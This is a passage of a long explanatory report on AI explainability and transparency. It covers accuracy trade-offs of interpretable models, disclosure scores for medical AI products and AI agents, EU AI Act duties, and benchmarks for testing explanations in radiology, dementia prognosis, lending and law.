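Koike also questions whether the more accurate additive models are explainable. By default, the EBM can use five times as many pairs as there are factors. For the 13 factors in the rental data, that means up to 65 maps as well as 13 curves, many of them irregular. BAM is easier to inspect but less accurate on both data sets in the table. Adding components generally improved its accuracy, so users can choose between a more accurate model and one with less to inspect.

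Other studies report rankings, which don't show how much accuracy is lost. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models on small regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number. An EBM had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, at 1.63. They had also used TabPFN to help choose the EBM's interactions, so a black box can help build an explainable model.

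*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 data sets, and the EBM ranked well below the best black boxes. The models were tuned extensively, so this is a harder test than Koike's. But TabArena rates models by Elo, a chess system based on how often one model beats another. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time, whether by 0.1 points of accuracy or by 10. A bank would need to know the margins to decide whether the EBM is accurate enough.

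A benchmark that tests only a weak explainable model could exaggerate the accuracy cost, because explainable models differ in accuracy. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs were consistently strong at predicting numbers, while the methods differed less at sorting cases into two categories. The study included no black boxes, so it didn't measure the accuracy cost itself. A neural network can also serve as the explainable model. *XNNTab (2025)* uses sparse autoencoders to make one interpretable, and reports accuracy equal to or slightly below XGBoost's on most of its data sets.

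Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well for tabular data, provided the explainable model can use pairs of factors. But the bike rental data show that a bank can't assume the claim holds for its own data.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores a photograph on named concepts, which can take the place of the meaningful columns in a table. For each possible answer, the model multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results. If "curved beak" scores 0.8 and its weight for hawk is 2, the concept adds 1.6 to hawk's total.

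The bottleneck can reduce accuracy because the model has to discard anything the concepts don't cover. If two species differ only in wing pattern and no concept describes wings, the model can't reliably tell them apart. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in each training image. Newer ones can generate lists of concepts automatically, so covering more of the relevant details takes less work.

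However, a small loss of accuracy may be a bad sign. Researchers have found that concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Suppose an ordinary classifier is 90% accurate and a concept model is 84% accurate. If a new version of the concept model reaches 89%, the developers may have found better concepts, or its "curved beak" score may now also carry information about wings. In the second case, the extra information raises accuracy but makes the model's explanations less faithful.

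Karadag and colleagues point out that researchers still judge these models mainly by accuracy, plus a few chosen examples of explanations. Their benchmark, CBX-Bench, scores explanations separately from accuracy. A fair comparison needs both measures, a test for leakage, and a record of whether experts can correct the concepts. If a bird expert can correct the model's answer by changing a wrong "curved beak" score, the model may be more accurate in use than when it works alone.

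### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off directly in language models. The OpenAI researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of such a model connects to few others, which should make its circuits easier to trace.

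They measured capability by how well a model predicted the next piece of code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a set standard, then counted the remaining connections, treating a model with fewer connections as more interpretable.

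Setting more weights to zero without enlarging the model made it more interpretable but less capable. Enlarging the model improved this tradeoff, so a larger model could be both more interpretable and more capable. The sparse models used circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar capability. One complete circuit for closing strings had 12 parts and 9 connections.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on what researchers hold constant. If the sparse and dense models are equally capable, the loss is zero by definition, but the sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run. With equal computing power, the sparse model would be much less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, and they found it difficult to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping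 them interpretable.

The number of connections is also an imperfect measure of whether people can understand a circuit. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were chosen to look simple. The results did help them predict errors. One circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal. Long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar capability.

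*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* found that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes models more interpretable, but it doesn't reduce the loss in accuracy.

### When a language model has to explain itself

Asking a language model for an explanation can change its answers, even though the model's design stays the same. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In-context learning means putting solved examples in the prompt for the model to follow, without further training. Some prompts contained six examples, with or without explanations of the correct answers. Others contained no examples and asked either for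 an answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Answer only | Reasoning first | Six examples | Examples with the model's own explanations | Examples with GPT-4o mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
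| Spotting sarcasm | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 |
| True-or-false logic | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Judging causes | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 |

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 56 points on mathematics and 29 on logic, but made almost no difference on common-sense questions or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a model relied on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly used it for easy science questions.

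Adding the models' own explanations to the examples raised average accuracy by 2 points, but only because accuracy on logic rose by almost 21 points. Accuracy fell on four of the six tasks, and the average for the five tasks other than logic fell by nearly 2 points. GPT-4o mini's explanations helped on five of the six tasks.

The content of the explanations affected accuracy, but higher accuracy is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. When Dhaini and colleagues attached explanations to the wrong examples, average accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower than when examples chosen for faithfulness kept their own explanations. Choosing the models' most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy by only about 1 point on average. The two faithfulness measures gave conflicting results for roughly half the explanations, and the effects varied widely between models. On mathematics,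 choosing explanations by one of the measures raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 37 points and cut Mistral 7B's by 41.

The figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than these models and many of which reason before answering by default. A letter that the loan assistant writes after its decision can't change that decision, but reasoning written beforehand can make it better or worse, so the bank should measure accuracy with and without that reasoning.

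### Side effects of privacy, fairness and robustness

Developers also change models for reasons unrelated to explanation, and these changes can affect both accuracy and explainability. In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to identify gender from faces in four data sets. They changed the training to improve one property at a time and measured the effect on the others.

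| Change to training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Fairness methods | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability and robustness; in less biased models, fairness too |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |
| Local Gradient Alignment | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |

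Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that nobody can identify the people in the data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some set-ups. Data augmentation, which trains a model on more varied versions of its images, was the only method tested that improved both explainability and accuracy. No method improved all four of privacy, fairness, explainability and robustness.

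These results show that explainability and accuracy don't always conflict, since data augmentation raised both and differential privacy lowered both. Only Local Gradient Alignment raised explainability while lowering accuracy. But the experiments covered one narrow task, and the explainability results depend on the chosen metrics, which often give conflicting results. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews conflicts between each pair of five properties of trustworthy AI and argues that researchers should consider all five at once. Stanford HAI notes that no shared framework exists for comparing these trade-offs.

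### Reporting accuracy and explanation quality together

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A benchmark could adopt the weaker rule without a change in the law, and developers would then have to at least try an interpretable model.

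For a fair comparison, developers should tune both kinds of model with equal care and test them on the same cases. They should also report the uncertainty. In the bank's test, the black box was right and the points table wrong on 60 loans, and the reverse was true on 40. With only 1,000 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point loss of accuracy runs from about 0 to 4 points, so the bank can't be sure whether the loss is negligible or substantial.

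The benchmark should publish accuracy and explanation quality as separate figures, and plot them for several models. A combined score would conceal whether a model did well because it was accurate or because it was easy to explain. The plot should include a trivial model, such as one that approves everyone, to show how much accuracy is possible without any real analysis. The benchmark should state how it measures explanation quality, because an EBM with dozens of maps does well on exactness but badly on how much there is to read. If the explainable model needs far more computing power or expert time, as the sparse transformers do, the benchmark should report that beside the accuracy figures.

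Finally, the bank needs to know which kinds of errors account for the loss of accuracy. Twenty extra errors in 1,000 could be loans to people who don't repay, which cost the bank money, or refusals of people who would have repaid, which harm the applicants.

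## Scoring what is disclosed about one application

How a bank uses a loan assistant determines whether the bank or its applicants bear the consequences of the assistant's errors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does not cover this use, because it scores model developers. Other schemes score a finished product on what the company discloses about the product's purpose, the people it was tested on, its error rate for each group, its known limits, and who can overrule it.

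Error rates for separate groups matter because an average can conceal them. Suppose the assistant correctly judges 828 of 900 files from employees but only 60 of 100 from self-employed people. Its overall error rate would be 11.2%, but its error rate for the self-employed would be 40%.

### Radiology products in Europe

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 AI products that companies could legally sell to European radiology departments. All were in class IIb, a category of medium-to-high risk devices that can influence serious medical decisions. In January 2023 the researchers searched company websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about each product. They gave 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

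Vara, a German product that picks out normal mammograms in breast cancer screening, scored highest, with 33.5 of the 55 points. The table breaks down its score by group of questions, with points calculated from the percentages that Fehr and colleagues published.

| Subject | Questions | Vara's points |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 4 | 4 |
| How the company developed the product | 16 | 13.5 |
| Ethics and safeguards | 20 | 6.5 |
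| Test results and known limits | 15 | 9.5 |

Vara's developers had published more about their training data than almost any competitor. They had also published accuracy figures by screening site, scanner manufacturer and breast density, but not by ethnic group. They disclosed that the data may have included too few elderly women, because follow-up results for them were missing. They did not warn that nobody had yet tested the software outside Germany. Most of the lost points were for ethics and safeguards, where no company explained how it monitors its product for bias.

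As in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the number of questions on a topic determines its weight. Only three of the 55 questions concern known limits, such as the patients or hospitals for which nobody has tested the product. A company could disclose none of its product's limits and still score 94.5% by answering everything else fully. A hospital choosing software would probably give those three questions much more weight.

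The survey also found six products that explain their outputs to users. Only the company behind Transpara, which helps detect breast cancer, had published a check of whether the explanations pointed to the diseased area. That check doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful to how the product produces its outputs.

One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website. The ten products with open-access papers co-written by the company scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without such papers scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a company has published a study. Fehr and colleagues did not check whether the published information was correct, and some of it has probably changed since 2023.

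### Devices authorised in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it authorises. Researchers applied the AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score to 1,012 of these summaries, for AI devices authorised up to December 2024. The score has 17 categories, which cover how the company developed the model and how well it performs. The average was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported measure of performance.

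In 2021 the FDA issued principles of good practice for machine learning in medical devices. Average scores were 0.88 points higher afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Even the top of that range is little more than one extra category out of 17, so the voluntary principles seem to have had a small effect at best. Other changes over the same period could also explain the rise.

Information about patients was especially scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no report of the study population's demographics for 95.5% of devices and no bias assessment for 91.3%. A clinic with many older or darker-skinned patients could not learn from most of these summaries whether the company had tested the device on similar patients.

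A figure may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. The FDA may have received the data but left it out of its summary, or the company may have published it elsewhere. In many cases, nobody has done the study. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,059 cleared AI devices for radiology had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. The FDA clears many devices as substantially equivalent to existing ones, which doesn't require proof that patients do better. A disclosure score is zero both when a company withholds a result and when it never ran the test, although the two problems need different remedies.

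The American average of 19% and the European median of 29% are not comparable. The ACTR score is based only on the regulator's summaries, while Fehr and colleagues also used websites and papers, and the two schemes use different questions.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a company's customer database, with limited human involvement. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) made the first public database of such agents, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

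*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, covers fewer products than the first but in more depth. It describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each, such as which model the agent runs on, which actions need a user's approval, how a user can stop it, and whether it identifies itself as AI to the people it deals with. Only nine fields are unchanged from the first edition, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

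The index gives no total score, but its empty fields can be counted. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Of the 240 fields on safety and testing, eight per agent, 135 were empty (56%). Safety and testing fields were empty most often for platforms on which businesses build their own agents (66%), followed by agents that operate a browser (60%) and chat products with tools (44%).

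Information about who can override an agent was also incomplete. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that can act on their own. Some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individually.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The field for the risks Anthropic evaluated and the field for its findings both refer to the same section, on misuse of agents, in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The field for known incidents mentions a cyber-espionage campaign that used the product. A full set of entries therefore shows that information exists, but not that the tests were thorough or that the product is safe.

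Some fields may be empty because the researchers missed information. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. More replies might have filled many of the gaps, as they did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The researchers also left out agents built for a single field, such as law, so their index would not cover the bank's loan assistant.

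### Government records in the United Kingdom

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is an unscored template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the template has two tiers: a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for experts. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* describes records that cover the data and technology behind each tool, how officials manage its risks, and what part trained staff play in decisions.

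The government published the first version of the standard in November 2021 and tested it in 2022. The pilots had produced six records by the time the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation published its account. In February 2024, ministers announced that the standard would become compulsory for central government departments. Other public bodies are encouraged to use it.

Publication then sped up. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every qualifying tool identified in its departments as of March that year. The OECD reports that the government kept this promise and that the total had reached 125 records by April 2026. The promise did not cover the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools, so nobody reading the records could tell if a department had overlooked one. The number of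 records is weak evidence of completeness unless someone independently checks how many tools are in use.

The UK government also lets departments withhold information where disclosure could endanger people, help someone cheat the system, or harm commercial interests. The commercial exemption matters when a department buys software, because the supplier may regard the most useful details as trade secrets.

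### Levels of transparency for different people

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, the standard was published on 4 March 2022 and covers software, such as systems that recommend a diagnosis, as well as vehicles and care robots.

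Suppose a care robot knocks over a resident of a nursing home. An investigator needs a record of what the robot's sensors detected and which commands it carried out. The resident needs a short explanation of why the robot moved. A robot with excellent logs but only a printed manual might reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users. Separate levels are more useful than the average of 2.5 because neither group could learn what it needs to know from the average.

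An assessor can apply the standard to an existing robot, and a buyer can use it to specify the levels a new one must reach. A nursing home could demand a high level for residents and accept a lower one for lawyers. Unlike the medical surveys, the standard measures explanation as well as disclosure, but someone would still have to test whether the robot's answers are faithful.

### Good models inside poorly documented products

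Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents, nearly all of which run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies publish long system cards for their models, but only four of the agents have a system card that covers the agent itself. The researchers generally don't count tests of a model alone as tests of an agent, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that sometimes misreads an instruction does little harm when it drafts letters for a loan officer to check, but the same mistake could be expensive if the bank lets it transfer money.

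IBM's Granite model ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the company's platform for building agents, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of the four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent. The model's score doesn't cover what a customer needs to know when an agent starts doing something harmful.

Responsibility for an application can also be split among companies, none of which knows everything about it. HubSpot sells a platform called Breeze, on which businesses set up agents to work with their customer records. HubSpot can't foresee every way businesses will use Breeze. The platform runs on OpenAI models that it selects automatically and that the businesses can't inspect. Agents need a person's approval to act by default, but a business can let them act without it when an event triggers them. HubSpot reports that an outside company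 tested the system's security by trying to break in, but it doesn't publish the methods or results.

The bank is in a similar position. It can disclose what the loan assistant is for, which instructions and documents the bank added, how often the assistant is wrong for self-employed applicants, and which staff can reverse a refusal. If the developer has published nothing about its training data, the bank can't disclose where that data came from or whether it under-represented people like the applicant. The bank also can't rule out that its test files, if they were ever public, were in the training data. If the developer changes the model without telling the bank, the bank's published error rates may no longer be right.

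In the scheme that Fehr and colleagues used, 16 of the 55 questions concern how a product was developed. A company that could answer none of these because its model's developer disclosed nothing would score at most 39 points, or 71%, however open it was about everything else. A single published score would not show whether the product's maker or the model's developer was responsible for the missing answers.

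Testing can replace some of the missing information. The bank can measure error rates on its own applicants without the training data. But many organisations don't run such tests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in hospitals, cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. Those hospitals share responsibility with the developer for the missing subgroup results.

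### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give some of this information to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The provider is usually the company that develops the system. Its instructions to deployers must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people and what information it can provide to help explain its outputs. Article 13 does not guarantee the public disclosure that Fehr and colleagues want, because the instructions go to deployers.

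Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission may also limit Article 13 for products whose own safety laws give at least equivalent protection.

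Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human was involved in the decision. The deployer has to answer, relying on what the provider supplied under Article 13.

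Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the article that defines them, so the right probably has little practical force before December 2027. After that, systems already on the market will generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. An applicant refused in 2028 by an old, unchanged loan assistant might therefore have no claim under Article 86. A patient whose scan was read by a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device would not have one either.

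The AI Act's amended Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. This applies to general-purpose models even when they are free and open-source. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documents and known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. These provisions are also postponed until December 2027, so until then the bank has to obtain this information through its own contract.

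Article 50 of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Before then, Staufer and colleagues had found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents in their index, so a new edition would show whether the law has changed anything.

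The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption would not cover products such as Vara.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that come with certified health-record software. It required the software's developers to tell users about each tool's purpose, training data and testing, including fairness tests. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so they may no longer apply.

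## Testing explanations in medicine, credit, law and science

EU law gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation but does not specify how to test one. Researchers have built tests for several fields. The definition of a good explanation differs by field, and so does the source of the reference answer that explanations are compared with.

| Field | What a good explanation does | Where the reference answer comes from |
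|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Highlights the diseased area | Radiologists who outline it |
| Dementia prognosis | States which tests are missing and whether they would matter | The model's own prediction once researchers restore the missing test |
| Loan refusals | Gives the main reasons specifically | The law sets a standard, but there is no answer key |
| Court opinions | Finds the passages that justify the decision | Law students who mark them |
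| Company reports | Gives an answer and the passage behind it | Software that writes the questions and copies out the passages |
| Molecules | Highlights the atoms that decide the label | A chemical rule |

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Software that reads chest X-rays often displays a heat map beside its diagnosis, so that a doctor can notice if the diagnosis depends on the wrong part of the image. CheXlocalize, a public benchmark, tests such maps on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines are the reference answer. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which gives a human score for comparison. The benchmark's makers tested seven heat-map methods on ten kinds of finding, from an enlarged heart to tubes and pacemakers, using two scores:

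overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline

hit rate = findings where the map's hottest pixel is inside the reference outline ÷ all findings

If the reference outline covers 100 squares of the image, the heat map marks 200, and they share 80, the overlap is 80 ÷ 220, or 0.36. The hit rate is less strict because it requires only one point to fall inside the outline.

The best method overall was Grad-CAM, which calculates influence on a coarse grid and stretches the result over the image. Its overlap was on average 24% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small or irregular shapes. A map could be poor even when the classifier was accurate. The classifier ranked an X-ray with a tube or other device above one without 97% of the time, but the map's hottest pixel was on the device in only 36% of cases.

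Radiologists also disagree with one another. The second group's average overlap with the reference outlines was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the heat maps' overlap with the reference was more than twice the second group's. A low overlap for consolidation is weak evidence against a heat map, because radiologists draw its edges so differently. When a map misses the disease, the error may come from either the classifier or the method used to make the map.

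Some heat maps locate abnormalities less accurately than a guess made without seeing the patient's X-ray. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested several heat-map methods on collapsed lungs and compared them with an average of the outlines from other patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the methods. The methods' scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224.

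Doctors mainly need to know whether a map can warn them of a wrong diagnosis. Heat maps gave clinicians little protection from a biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, and a larger experiment without clinicians suggests one reason. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map without a radiologist's help:

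enrichment = share of the map's weight on the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

A map with 60% of its weight on a chest that fills 40% of the image scores 1.5, and an evenly spread map scores 1. If plausible maps accompany correct diagnoses, the map for a correct alarm should usually score higher than the map for a false one. The table shows how often it did, compared with 50% by chance, for Grad-CAM maps from one of the classifiers, a convolutional network.

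| Hospital | Enrichment | The classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Chapagai and colleagues also used NIH data to build an error detector that combined the classifier's confidence with enrichment. Among NIH alarms with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector treated concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead evidence that an alarm was correct, and including the maps made the detector worse. A hospital therefore can't safely adopt a rule for reading heat maps that is based on another hospital's patients.

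The Grad-CAM maps had passed a randomisation check like Adebayo and colleagues', so they depended on what the classifiers had learned, but they still didn't reveal the errors. Enrichment is a crude measure, though, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the right one. The experiment is strong evidence against using enrichment to warn of errors, but weaker evidence against heat maps in general.

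### Hiding and restoring medical tests

A doctor with incomplete records needs to know what evidence is missing and whether it is worth getting. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tests explanations for this purpose. In the study, a model predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. An attribution method scores the influence of each source of evidence, and a language model turns the scores into a short report for a doctor.

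Kamalov took 307 people with complete records and hid every combination of four costly tests: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. He then restored the hidden tests and ran the model again. A report that says a missing test would change the assessment is correct if:

|prediction with the test restored − prediction without it| ≥ 0.10

Suppose the predicted risk is 40% without the PET scan and 55% with it. A report that says the scan would make no difference to the prediction is wrong. The reference answer comes from the model's behaviour, so the test measures faithfulness without anyone having to judge whether the report sounds right. It doesn't measure whether the scan would benefit the patient, because the new prediction could also be wrong.

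One fault arises before the language model writes anything. Most ways of handling a missing test put something in its place, such as the average result, and the attribution method then gives the substitute credit:

phantom share = total size of the scores for missing tests ÷ total size of all scores

This share averaged between 12% and 23%, depending on the method the model used to handle missing tests. With all four tests missing, it was between 28% and 45%. None of these methods reduced it to zero.

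The written reports covered 40 of the patients. Kamalov compared three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family with Claude Sonnet 5.5 under four sets of instructions. The table shows how often the reports mentioned that a test was missing and how often their claims about its value were correct.

| Instructions | Small models: mentioned | Small models: correct | Sonnet 5.5: mentioned | Sonnet 5.5: correct |
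|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement that tests are missing | 47.9% | 38.7% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| Missing tests named | 88.1% | 26.8% | 88.2% | 6.3% |
| Fixed template | 84.8% | 40.5% | 94.5% | 81.5% |
| Template, with wrong claims sent back | 83.6% | 69.4% | 95.2% | 99.9% |

The last row makes the reports look better than they would be in a clinic. The checker could send back wrong claims about a test's value only because Kamalov had the hidden results. A doctor whose patient has never had the scan can't run that check.

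Across all four sets of instructions, the missing test actually changed the prediction by at least 0.10 in only 17% of the cases where Sonnet made a claim. Always answering "no change" would therefore have been right about 83% of the time, slightly more often than Sonnet with the template. For the small models, the same answer would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than even their corrected reports.

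Claims about the direction of each influence were more accurate. A language model judged a sample of the small models' claims of this kind and found that 87% agreed with the attribution scores when there was no statement that tests were missing. But each report contained almost nine such claims, and 57% of the reports had at least one wrong. The share of reports with an error matters more because a doctor reads the whole report.

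Another language model annotated 50 of the small models' reports to check the automatic scoring, and a memory clinic physician reviewed the annotations. In 27 reports, a claim contradicted the attribution scores or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. The rule-based checker had flagged none of them. One report treated four missing tests as reassuring negative results. The physician confirmed all 50 annotations unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than an independent reading would have been.

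The bank could use this design with old, complete files. It could remove a payslip, ask the loan assistant whether seeing it would change its recommendation, and then put the payslip back to check the answer.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires lenders to give the actual reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness.

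But a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. The commentary lets the letter say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This reason can be true and lawful but almost useless to the applicant, because it doesn't tell her how long would be enough, and she can only wait.

Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

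| Factor | Refused applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| Payment history | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Debts | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 57 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in payment history (8 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and in income (10 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are faithful to the points table, but the first is more useful to her because it shows what separates her from an approval. A benchmark that accepts only one reason would mark one of them wrong.

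FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, worked with researchers at Stanford to test commercial and open-source tools that identify why a machine learning model refused someone credit. In their 2022 results, some tools reliably found factors that had driven a refusal, but quality varied from tool to tool. A lender therefore needs to test a tool on its own model before using it to write refusal letters.

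*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) is software for comparing explanation methods on data about people. It runs SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which looks for small changes to an input that would reverse the output. The data sets are the COMPAS court records, the Adult Income census data and past loans from LendingClub. The software scores each explanation's fidelity, its stability under small changes to the input, and the number of factors it includes.

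ExplainBench uses data from these fields but doesn't test how explanations are used in them. Its three scores are calculated the same way whatever the data describe. None of them measures whether a reason for refusing credit meets Regulation B, or whether a defendant could use an explanation to challenge a risk score. The Adult Income task predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, which isn't a decision that anyone is notified of. DiCE comes closest to what a refused applicant needs, but Afful acknowledges that people may not be able to act on its suggestions, and ExplainBench includes no test with users.

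The paper also has no results. Its introduction promises case studies and a quantitative comparison of the methods, but the sections that should contain them are a discussion and a conclusion. Someone could use ExplainBench to build a benchmark for lending, but it gives a bank no evidence about which method to choose.

### Evidence in court opinions and company reports

A lawyer who reads a summary of a case wants to know which passages support it. Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues (2025), in *AnnoCaseLaw*, collected 471 US court opinions on negligence. Three final-year law students, supervised by a legal scholar, marked more than 12,000 passages in five categories. One of the harder categories for language models is the court's application of the law to the facts, where the students had to mark only the reasoning needed to reach the decision. A language model reads the whole opinion and selects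 sentences, which receive two scores:

precision = selected sentences that the students marked ÷ all selected sentences

recall = selected sentences that the students marked ÷ all sentences that the students marked

The table gives results from a version of the paper revised in October 2026.

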